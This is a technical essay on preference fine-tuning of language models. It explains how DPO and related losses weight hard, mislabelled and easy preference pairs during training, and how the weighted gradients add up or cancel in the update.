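# Hard examples in preference-based fine-tuning: how a small part of the data can set the direction of learning

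## Preference pairs, their margins and what makes a pair hard

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label for which answer a person or another model judged better. Over many thousands of examples, training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable relative to answers like the others. Developers use it for qualities such as tone and tact, which people recognise but struggle to write down as rules.

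A model trained only to predict the next word of internet text mostly just continues whatever it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model starts with George W. Bush and then moves on to John McCain, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

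Lambert divides those later stages into three types. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers word by word, which teaches it the format of question and answer. Preference fine-tuning works mostly on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness. Unlike SFT data, which contain only answers to imitate, preference data also include bad answers, which give the model a signal about what to avoid.

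### A preference pair

Each example in the data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) prints several real pairs from a small dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. One prompt asks for spaces to be added to a run-together sentence about roof railings for cars. The chosen answer is the same sentence with the spaces put in. The rejected answer is written as if by someone giggling, bouncing and squealing, and it explains that cars have roofs.

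Human annotators originally decided which answer in each pair was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reports that most of the popular datasets are now synthetic. A strong model rates answers from other models, and the ratings determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected. UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 prompts, was the first dataset of this kind, and researchers still use it often. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Neither method guarantees that the chosen answer is better in every pair.

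### Two routes from pairs to a trained model

Both of the main routes rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of answer A winning against answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of five points gives more than 99%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

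The older method has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. It is usually the SFT model with an extra layer on top, and its loss (the quantity that training minimizes) on each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the objective subtracts a penalty equal to a coefficient beta (β) times a measure of how far the language model has moved from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

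Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the observation that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and q(y|x) for the probability under the reference model. For any score function r, the best possible p is

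p(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the two answers in a pair share a prompt, hence they share Z(x), and it drops out of the difference that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training and the reference model:

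DPO loss = −log σ( β · log [p(chosen|x) / q(chosen|x)] − β · log [p(rejected|x) / q(rejected|x)] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the trained model's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. So the loss on a pair is −log σ(margin), which falls as the margin grows.

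Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −30, and after some training these become −35 and −32. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, so the margin is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. The model still gives the rejected answer about twenty times the probability of the chosen one (e³ ≈ 20), even though the pair looks fairly well learned from its margin and loss. This can happen because the margin measures how the two answers' log-probabilities have changed since the start of preference training, not which answer is now more likely.

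When DPO starts from the reference model, as it normally does, every margin is zero at the first step. Every pair therefore has the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69), and by this measure no pair is harder than any other.

### What a training step adds up

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Together, these rates give the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and a basic training step moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

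Each training step usually uses a batch of pairs; Gao and colleagues used batches of 64 or 128. The batch's loss is the average of its pairs' losses, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. A pair with a large gradient contributes a lot to that average, unless other gradients in the batch point the opposite way. In DPO, one factor in the size of each pair's gradient is the pair weight, a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the margin shrinks or turns negative.

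### Several things called hard

Gao and colleagues recommend leaving out the hardest half of UltraFeedback. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the hardest tenth of several datasets, including UltraFeedback. Both groups report mostly better results than DPO on the full data. They measure hardness differently, which may or may not be enough to explain why their recommendations conflict, but resolving the conflict requires knowing what each group measured.

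In the sense closest to the mechanics of training, a hard pair is one with a small or negative margin under the model being trained, and this is what "hard pair" means when used without qualification. This hardness changes from step to step, and it is difficult to use for choosing data in advance because all margins are zero at the start. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the margin with a different model that has already had preference training, together with that model's own reference. A pair that is hard for this outside model may not be hard for the model that will train on it.

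Whether a pair counts as hard can depend on how a method treats the sign of its margin. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed value, so a pair with a margin of −5 counts as extremely hard. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the absolute value, so the same pair counts as one whose responses the model scores far apart, and it falls at the opposite end of the ranking. Oddly, the mathematical argument that Qi and colleagues give for their method sets negative margins aside as undesirable, while their selection rule puts those pairs first.

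Another family of measures doesn't depend on the language model. It uses the score gap, the difference between the ratings that a human, a judge model or a reward model gave the two answers. A small gap suggests a near-tie, which is hard because a careful judge might prefer either answer. On UltraFeedback, near-ties for the judge are mostly not near-ties for the model in training. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the reward model's score gaps and the language model's margins, and some pairs had large positive margins but strongly negative gaps. Margins from two language models of different sizes, with one and three billion parameters, did correlate strongly. The margin therefore seems to measure something fairly stable between models of one family and rather different from what reward models measure.

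Gao and colleagues measure what they call validation loss. They split the dataset at random into halves, train a model with DPO on each half, and compute the DPO loss on every pair using the model that did not see it. They repeat the split three times, which gives six models and three loss values per pair, and take the mean. Since the loss is −log σ(margin), validation loss is also a measure of margin, but for models that did not train on the pair. A model may have a good margin on a pair it trained on because it memorised the pair, but it gets a good margin on a held-out pair only if it learned the same ranking from the rest of the data. A high validation loss therefore means that the models did not learn the pair's ranking from the other pairs, or learned the reverse.

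The same paper defines a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which the margin on that held-out pair stays above 0.4. Across 40 runs on four models of two to nine billion parameters, 300 test pairs reached this point in much the same order each time. Averaged over runs, learned step and validation loss rank the pairs almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for each model, so validation loss can replace the learned step and takes less compute. The 0.4 threshold is low, so a pair can count as learned while it still has most of its initial weight in the loss gradient. That weight is 0.50 for an untouched pair and still 0.40 at a margin of 0.4.

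Finally, there is the mislabelled pair, whose chosen answer is worse than the rejected one by the dataset's own standard. Whether a pair is mislabelled depends on the data, not on any model. Huang and colleagues found a clear example. The prompt contains a passage, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the passage does not say. The passage does not say, but "No answer" is the rejected reply because the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher. The language model's own measure, length-adjusted probability without a reference model, was 5.5 higher for the correct reply. The pair was therefore easy by the score gap but very hard by the signed margin.

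### One pair, several verdicts

Three invented pairs show how far the measures can come apart.

In the first pair, the prompt is "What is 7 times 8?" The rejected answer is "56". The chosen answer is a cheerful paragraph that arrives at 54, which a judge model biased toward cheerful answers scored five points higher. In the second, a doctor asks whether to go along with a family that wants a diagnosis kept from the patient. The chosen answer weighs the considerations on each side, and the rejected answer is a joke about doctors. In the third, the prompt asks for a name for a grey cat. The chosen answer is "Ash." and the rejected answer is "Ooh, how about Smoke!" The judge scored these two almost equally, but nearly everywhere else in the dataset the plain answer beats the gushing one.

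Suppose also that, midway through training, the model being trained happens to have the same margins as the models trained on the other half of the data.

| Invented pair | Score gap (ten-point scale) | Margin | Loss under a model trained on the other half | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times 8 | 5 | −2.0 | 2.13 | wrong |
| The doctor's dilemma | 7 | +3.0 | 0.05 | right |
| The grey cat | 0.2 | +2.5 | 0.08 | right, barely |

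The cat pair is the only one of the three that is hard by score gap. It is easy by margin and by validation loss, while the multiplication pair is hard by both. If the model trains on the same data several more times, it may memorise the false product, and its margin on that pair might rise to +1.5, which would make the pair easy by margin. The pair's validation loss would stay at 2.13, because it is computed with models that never trained on the pair, and the label would still be wrong.

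The measures themselves cannot show how often hard pairs in real data are mislabelled. Of the three pairs with the highest validation loss that Gao and colleagues print, they judge two to be wrongly labelled. In one of these two, the prompt asks for a line about a ferry trip to be punctuated. Both answers punctuate it, but the chosen one then announces a long answer and adds unrequested travel information.

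### Hard questions are another matter

The difficulty of a pair can differ from the difficulty of its prompt. The doctor's dilemma is a hard question, but it makes an easy pair because the rejected answer is very poor. Punctuating a line about a ferry is a trivial request, but it produced one of the hardest pairs in its dataset.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured the difficulty of the prompts themselves. They had a model write ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with a reward model and treated prompts with lower mean scores as harder. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings for a sample of the prompts fell into the same quarter of the scale as this index in more than 85% of cases. That check matters because Bradley-Terry training constrains only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and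 colleagues show that two score functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the theory doesn't guarantee that mean scores are comparable across prompts.

The index is also a poor guide to the pair built from a prompt's answers. Xiao and colleagues pair the best and worst of five sampled answers, so a prompt with a very low average can still produce a pair with one decent answer and one terrible one.

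Question difficulty and pair difficulty partly overlap. Around the sixtieth percentile of validation loss, Gao and colleagues found correctly labelled pairs that required skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating from Japanese into Filipino. A model that cannot do the sum has little basis for ranking the two answers. Still, a finding about hard pairs does not extend to hard questions or moral dilemmas without separate evidence.

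### Three claims

Arguments about hard pairs often mix three separate claims. The most modest is that hard pairs get more weight, meaning that the loss scales their gradients by a larger factor. For DPO this follows almost directly from the algebra, although how much more weight they get depends on how far apart the margins have become.

Showing that hard pairs set the direction of the update takes more than showing that they have large weights, because the direction also depends on whether the pairs' gradients agree. If the gradients of a hundred heavily weighted pairs point in unrelated directions, they will largely cancel, and a thousand lightly weighted pairs with similar gradients can contribute more to the update.

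The strongest claim, and the one that matters for deployment, is that hard pairs determine how the model behaves on new inputs. Even if a few pairs set the entire direction of an update, the model's responses to most other prompts could stay the same or change in ways those pairs do not suggest. Qi and colleagues show that, among pairs with non-negative margins, those with smaller margins get more weight, and they interpret this as a sign of greater potential for learning. That interpretation moves directly from a modest claim about weight to the strongest claim, about behaviour. The derivation supports only the claim about weight, so the evidence about behaviour has to come from their benchmark scores.

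## How the loss weights each pair as training goes on

That hard pairs get more weight follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, and the derivation is short. Write m for a pair's margin, regrouped so that each bracket involves only one model:

m = β · [log p(chosen|x) − log p(rejected|x)] − β · [log q(chosen|x) − log q(rejected|x)]

The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). Raising the margin by a tiny amount therefore lowers the loss by σ(−m) times that amount. How the margin depends on the parameters is simpler than it looks, because the reference model q is frozen. The second bracket is a constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. With ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives

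∇ loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log p(chosen|x) − ∇ log p(rejected|x)]

A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, and therefore in the direction of the bracket, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Beta is the same for every pair, and the factor σ(−m) is the pair weight. If the implicit rewards were true scores, Bradley-Terry would give the chosen answer a probability of σ(m) of winning, and the pair weight is one minus that probability. A weight of 0.9 therefore means that the chosen answer has only a 10% chance of winning according to the model's implicit rewards.

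The bracketed term also varies between pairs in both length and direction, so two pairs with equal weights can have gradients of different sizes. Sasaki and Sato (2026) point out in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that the contributions of words shared by the two answers tend to cancel, particularly near the beginning. A pair of nearly identical answers may therefore have a small gradient even at full weight.

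Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left out the weight. This is not very surprising, since without the weight, training pushes just as hard on a pair after the model has separated its two answers.

### The first step

At the first step, every margin is 0, so every weight is σ(0), or one half. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of DPO in which the margin is a linear function of the parameters. Its first step is β/2 times the average difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. This average is unweighted, so the pairs that later prove hard count as much as the rest. If 5 pairs in 100 will prove hard, they have 5% of the total weight at this step.

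Pairs can start with different weights when the reference model is not the starting model. *Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a guiding reference model that has already had preference training. If the guide separates a pair's answers more widely than the starting model does, the pair begins with a negative margin and a weight above one half. The pairs that the guide learned best therefore start with the largest weights.

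### What happens as easy pairs are learned

Hard pairs come to dominate mostly because the weights of easy pairs shrink. A pair's weight can never exceed 1, so even the worst-ranked pair can at most double its initial weight, but an easy pair's weight can keep shrinking toward zero. Once a pair's margin m is well above zero, its weight is close to e^(−m), so each further point of margin divides it by about 2.7.

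Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs and training is partway through. For 95 of them, the log of p/q is now 40 higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. For the other 5, it is 10 lower, perhaps because their labels are wrong and learning from the other pairs has pushed the difference below zero. With beta at 0.1, the margins are 4 and −1, and the weights are 0.018 and 0.731. The 95 easy pairs have a total weight of 1.7 and the 5 hard ones have 3.7, which is 68% of the total. If the hard pairs had stayed at a margin of zero, with their original weight of one half each, they would still have 59% of the total weight.

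With beta at 0.01, the same log-ratio differences give margins of 0.4 and −0.1. The weights are then 0.40 and 0.525, and the 5 hard pairs account for about 6% of the total weight, only slightly more than at the first step.

The table scales the same invented example up and down to represent earlier and later points in training.

| Log-ratio difference, 95 easy pairs | Log-ratio difference, 5 hard pairs | Hard pairs' share of weight, β = 0.1 | Hard pairs' share of weight, β = 0.01 |
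|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | −5 | 22% | 5.7% |
| 40 | −10 | 68% | 6.4% |
| 60 | −15 | 95% | 7.4% |

Whether hard pairs dominate the weights depends on beta and on how far training has gone. Both values of beta are realistic. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried exactly these two when tuning DPO and most of its relatives. But the comparison holds the log-ratio differences fixed, and a real run with a smaller beta may well move further from the reference. To reach a margin of 4 at a beta of 0.01, a pair needs a log-ratio difference of 400. A rejected answer of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) would produce that difference if each token became 2.7 times less probable.

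The total weight also shrinks, from 50 at the start to 5.4 in the snapshot with beta at 0.1, but this need not make the training steps nine times smaller. Yuan and colleagues train with AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Once that average has adjusted, scaling every gradient by the same factor makes little difference to the steps, and each pair's share of the total weight matters most.

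*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem that hard examples dominate the gradient because their weights stay well away from zero. It defines hard examples as those whose log-ratio difference is of order 1/β. The weight calculation is correct, but when β is 0.01, 1/β is 100, so all hundred pairs in the snapshot count as hard. So does every pair in any dataset at the first step. The argument also leaves out the number of easy pairs, and enough of them can outweigh a few hard ones even if each has a tiny weight.

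Beta's effect on finished models is harder to interpret. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from an earlier study in which the best value depended on the data. As beta rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% where the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers was small, but rose from 7% to 31% where the gap was large. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that with small gaps, a low beta gives most pairs about equal weight, while with large gaps, a high beta gives more weight to wrongly ordered pairs and less to those already far apart. That may be right, but beta also sets how strongly DPO holds the model near the reference, and comparing win rates at different betas cannot separate the two effects.

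### Labels that disagree

If a pair always appears with the same label, its weight never reaches zero, and the loss keeps rewarding a larger margin. When raters disagree, the net weight can reach zero. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyses a setting in which either answer may be labelled the winner, according to Bradley-Terry probabilities. The net weight on a pair is then the true probability that one answer wins minus the probability given by the model's implicit rewards.

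Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The force toward A is 70σ(−m) and the force toward B is 30σ(m), where m is the margin in A's favour. The forces balance when σ(m) is 0.7, at a margin of about 0.85. Each of the 70 majority labels then has a weight of 0.3 and each of the 30 minority labels has a weight of 0.7, so each group's total weight is 21. The minority labels have half of the total weight, but the two forces cancel and the model doesn't move, which is one reason to distinguish weight from direction.

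Preference datasets typically give each pair one label, so this balance cannot arise within a single pair. Something like it could arise between similar pairs with opposite labels.

### Measurements in training runs

Sasaki and Sato added up each pair's weight over the course of training. For 1,000 pairs, they calculated the share of the total that came from the 10% of pairs with the largest sums. If all pairs had equal weights, this share would be 10%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from about 11% to between 44% and 52% within three epochs, or passes through the data. For two much smaller GPT-2 models, it rose from about 11% to between 40% and 44%, but over 1,000 epochs.

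These figures understate how concentrated the weight was late in training. They are based on sums over the whole run, including the early steps, when all weights were near one half. For the top tenth of pairs to hold 44% or more of the total, their share in the later steps must have been even larger.

It is less clear whether ordinary runs become this concentrated. Yuan and colleagues, following common practice, train for one epoch on about 61,000 pairs. In a run like theirs, the model trains on each pair only once, so the pair's weight at that point depends entirely on what the model has learned from other pairs. Three passes through 1,000 pairs give the model much more opportunity to memorise easy pairs, which lowers their weights. The share should also vary with beta, for the reasons given in the snapshot. The experiment is good evidence that large differences in weight develop in models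 of this size, but the 50% figure can't be assumed to hold for other runs.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients themselves, which also reflect the varying length of the bracket. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on safety preferences and tracked how much of each batch's gradient energy (a measure of gradient size) came from the top 30% of its pairs. The energy was spread fairly evenly early on and became steadily more concentrated over three epochs. Meanwhile, the margin and ranking accuracy on validation data stalled or got worse.

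Liu and colleagues call this concentration gradient dominance and treat it as a failure of DPO. Repeated passes through the same data could produce both the concentration and the stall in validation results without one causing the other, although the timing suggests a link. As the model memorises its training pairs, their weights fall, and a few hard-to-learn pairs account for most of the gradient. Memorisation is also a standard reason for validation results to stall. Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs specifically to bring out the trend, whereas their own method normally trains for one.

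*Pre-DPO* plots the distribution of pair weights over the training set after training a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a beta of 0.01. The mean and median are higher with the guiding reference than with ordinary DPO, which the paper interprets as a sign that the guide leads to better use of the data. Some of the difference may come from the change of reference itself, because the same model has smaller margins, and therefore larger weights, when measured against a guide that already separates the pairs.

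### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

DPO's margin measures progress since the start of training, so a pair's weight can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. In the earlier worked example, the weight had fallen from 0.50 to 0.33 by the time the margin reached 0.7, even though the rejected answer was still about twenty times as probable as the chosen one.

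Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, the reference model puts the chosen answer's log-probability 3 below the rejected one's, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. With beta at 1, the margin is 2 and the weight is only 0.119. With beta at 0.1, the same gaps would give a weight of 0.45, so the example overstates the effect for typical settings. But an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so long answers could plausibly have gaps of 30 and 10, which give a weight of 0.119 even with beta at 0.1.

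Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues computed the starting gap for UltraFeedback with three reference models built on Llama-3-8B. Even the best one, which had already had preference training, gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. In a separate run, the SFT version of the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability in only 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO training. Their modified loss, which treats the reference as neutral on the pairs it ranks wrongly, raised this to 60.4%.

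Not all of these rankings are mistakes in any useful sense. Each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a detailed chosen answer of 300 words will nearly always be less probable than a rejected one of 20. A model can write excellent long answers and still count as wrong by this measure. If the label is wrong, the early loss of weight is helpful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify noise when the label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is right.

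Even when the reference model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, DPO starts the pair at a weight of one half and trains the model to widen that margin further.

### Other losses, other weights

Reward-model training uses the same logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores in place of the DPO margin. The pair weight is σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)), so it also shrinks as the model learns the pair. Without a reference model, the margins don't all start at exactly zero, and the initial weights are near one half only if the new scoring layer starts with small outputs. The formula also has no beta, so how quickly the weights spread out depends on how large the scores become.

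Other losses change the shape of the weight function. In the table, the weight is how strongly the loss pushes up a pair's margin, leaving out a constant shared by all pairs.

| Loss | Weight at margin m | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Hinge loss with a target of 1 | 1 below the target, 0 above it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO | ½ − m | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

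A hinge loss gives full weight to every pair below a target margin and none to pairs above it. In the snapshot with beta at 0.1, a target of 1 would put all the weight on the 5 hard pairs. With beta at 0.01, all 100 pairs would still be below the target, so the hard pairs would get 5% of the weight.

Cho's blog post *Continued musing on DPO* analyses a hinge version of DPO whose target is zero when its settings match DPO's. Every margin starts at zero, so the loss is already zero on every pair and there is almost nothing to learn. DPO's weights all start at one half, so Cho is mistaken in adding that ordinary DPO would also start very close to zero loss and learn very little.

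Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio difference. Since h is m/β, the slope is proportional to m − ½, which gives the weight in the table. Below the target margin of one half, the weight grows linearly and without limit as the margin falls. Above the target, the weight changes sign and the loss reduces the margin. Fan and colleagues note the same effect in their own squared loss and weaken it, because it makes rejected answers more probable and chosen answers less probable.

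With beta at 0.1, an IPO run would be unlikely to reach the snapshot, because the easy pairs would have settled near a margin of 0.5 instead of 4. With beta at 0.01, each easy pair would have a weight of 0.1 and each hard pair a weight of 0.6. The 5 hard pairs would then hold 24% of the total weight, about four times their share under DPO.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no reference model. Its reward for an answer is beta times the average log-probability per token. The loss subtracts a fixed target, gamma (γ), from the difference between the two rewards, so the weight is σ(γ − reward difference). Beta is much larger than in DPO because per-token averages differ far less than totals; Yuan and colleagues tried 2 and 10.

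SimPO has no reference model to cancel the model's initial preferences, so its weights differ between pairs from the first step. With gamma set to 0, a pair whose chosen answer leads by 0.5 in average log-probability has a weight of 0.076 at a beta of 5 and 0.007 at a beta of 10. A pair whose chosen answer trails by 0.5 has weights of 0.92 and 0.99 at those betas. At a beta of 10, the wrongly ranked pair therefore starts with nearly 150 times the weight of the correctly ranked one. Fan and colleagues conclude that beta acts as a filter in SimPO, removing pairs that the model already separates well.

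Raising gamma weakens this filter. At a beta of 2 and a gamma of 6, a pair with no lead has a weight of 0.998 and one with a lead of 0.5 has a weight of 0.993, so the loss weights them almost equally. At a gamma of 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.50. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B at these settings on data with small reward gaps, and the win rate was 3.2% with gamma at 6 and 49.5% with gamma at 1. The poor result at a gamma of 6 resembles what Rafailov and colleagues saw when they removed DPO's weight altogether, but a gamma of 6 also requires a much larger gap between the answers, which could itself be harmful.

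### Prompts that give no gradient in reinforcement learning

DPO gives the most weight to the hardest pairs, but reinforcement learning may give none to the hardest prompts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If one answer in eight is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*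 (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the only gradient left on them comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, if training includes that penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training a small Qwen model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates.

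## How the weighted gradients add up to one direction

A basic training step adds up one vector per pair. Write d for a pair's gradient difference, with beta included:

d = β · [∇ log p(chosen|x) − ∇ log p(rejected|x)]

The step moves the parameters in the direction of the sum of all pairs' d vectors, each multiplied by its pair's weight. A pair's effect on that direction therefore depends on its weight, the length of its d, and whether the other pairs' vectors point the same way. The weight shares in the previous section cover only the first of these three factors.

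### How long a pair's gradient is

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of one vector per token. Suppose one answer is four times as long as another. Its gradient would be four times as large if its token vectors all pointed the same way, and about twice as large if they pointed in unrelated directions. Real answers probably fall in between. At equal weights, pairs with long answers therefore tend to contribute more to the total gradient. SimPO's per-token average removes this advantage and may reverse it, because the average of unrelated vectors gets smaller as their number grows.

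Unlikely tokens also lengthen the gradient. In the last layer of a language model, a matrix turns an internal vector h into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. For this matrix, the gradient of a token's log-probability has a squared length of

‖h‖² · [(1 − p)² + the sum of the other tokens' squared probabilities]

where p is the token's own probability and ‖h‖ is the length of h. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of about 0.01‖h‖. A token with a probability of 0.01 has one of between 1 and 1.4‖h‖, which is roughly a hundred times as long. A few surprising words, such as a rare name or a sudden change of language, can therefore supply much of an answer's gradient. This calculation covers one layer, and the gradients of earlier layers need not follow it exactly.

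The two answers in a pair also affect each other's contribution. If g and g′ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, then

‖d‖² = β² · (‖g‖² + ‖g′‖² − 2 g·g′)

The last term accounts for the cancellation between the gradients of nearly identical answers. Gradients for the words before the first difference cancel exactly, because both answers have the same context up to that point. After it, the shared words follow different text, so their gradients cancel only in part. The inner product g·g′ also links the two answers' probabilities, so they often rise or fall together. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement.

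Sasaki and Sato found that more than 90% of the entries in a representative d were near zero in five models of 124 million to nine billion parameters. For an SFT gradient on the chosen answer alone, between 4% and 20% were. Some of this difference may come from the definitions, because d includes the factor beta and the SFT gradient doesn't, so a fixed cutoff for "near zero" would catch more of d's entries even if nothing cancelled. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the cancellation may disappear for pairs whose answers have nothing in common.

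A pair's weight can stay high because its vector is short. A small step on one pair raises that pair's margin in proportion to its weight times ‖d‖², so at equal weight, a pair whose vector is a tenth as long gains a hundredth as much margin. Suppose two 200-word answers differ in a single digit. Unless training on other pairs also raises this pair's margin, the margin may still be near zero, and the weight near 0.5, when the weights of easy pairs have fallen to 0.02. The pair then has 25 times the weight of an easy pair, but if its vector is one-fiftieth as long, it moves the parameters only half as much.

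What the two answers share also affects the direction of d. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the correct answer to a coding task is max(xs), the largest number in a list. If the rejected answer is min(xs), the two answers differ in whether they choose the largest or the smallest number. If the rejected answer is max(0, max(xs)), both choose the largest, and the only difference is an unwanted floor at zero.

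### Agreement and cancellation

The sum of N vectors of length 1 has length N if they all point the same way, but only about √N if their directions are unrelated. The squared length of a sum equals the sum of the squared lengths plus twice the inner product of every two vectors. For unrelated vectors, the inner products are negative about as often as positive, so they roughly cancel and the squared length is about N. So 100 hard pairs with weights of 0.9 and unrelated unit vectors produce a weighted sum of length about 9, while 1,000 easy pairs with weights of 0.02 and parallel unit vectors produce one of length 20.

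In a large dataset, even slight agreement between gradients makes their sum much longer. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this agreement. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If 10,000 unit vectors have an average pairwise cosine of just 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees, their sum has a length of about 1,000, compared with 100 if they were all at right angles to each other. A faint tendency across the dataset, such as a mild preference for bulleted lists, can therefore outweigh everything peculiar to individual pairs.

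Sometimes the gradients from the rejected answers cancel almost completely. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen answers are gold answers to factual questions and the rejected ones are samples from the reference model. The log-probability gradients of a model's own samples average to zero, though each may be large, because probabilities must add up to one and any change that raises some of them lowers others. At the first step, the rejected answers therefore contribute only sampling noise, and the expected direction is the same as for SFT on the chosen answers.

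Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a simplified kind of DPO, which generates new rejected answers during training, essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. They also point out that DPO has no learning signal when the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution. Each pair would still have a label and a weight, but the weighted gradients would cancel across the dataset.

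### Small groups that pull in opposite directions

The gradients from two groups of examples can cancel in the sum and still strongly affect training. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the whole training set for each step. They tracked the loss on every image and picked out those whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. Many of these images belonged to small groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels.

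Rosenfeld and Risteski's main example is bright blue sky, which appears mostly behind planes but also behind other things. A step that strengthens the link from sky to "plane" lowers the loss on images of planes and raises it by a similar amount on the other images with sky. Early in training, the model settles at a point where the two groups balance. It then becomes more sensitive to the sky, the steps begin to overshoot, and the losses on the two groups alternately rise and fall until the overall loss spikes. After each overshoot, the group with the higher loss has the larger gradient and dominates the next step. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found opposing groups in text, such as passages where a colon precedes "the" and passages where it precedes a new line.

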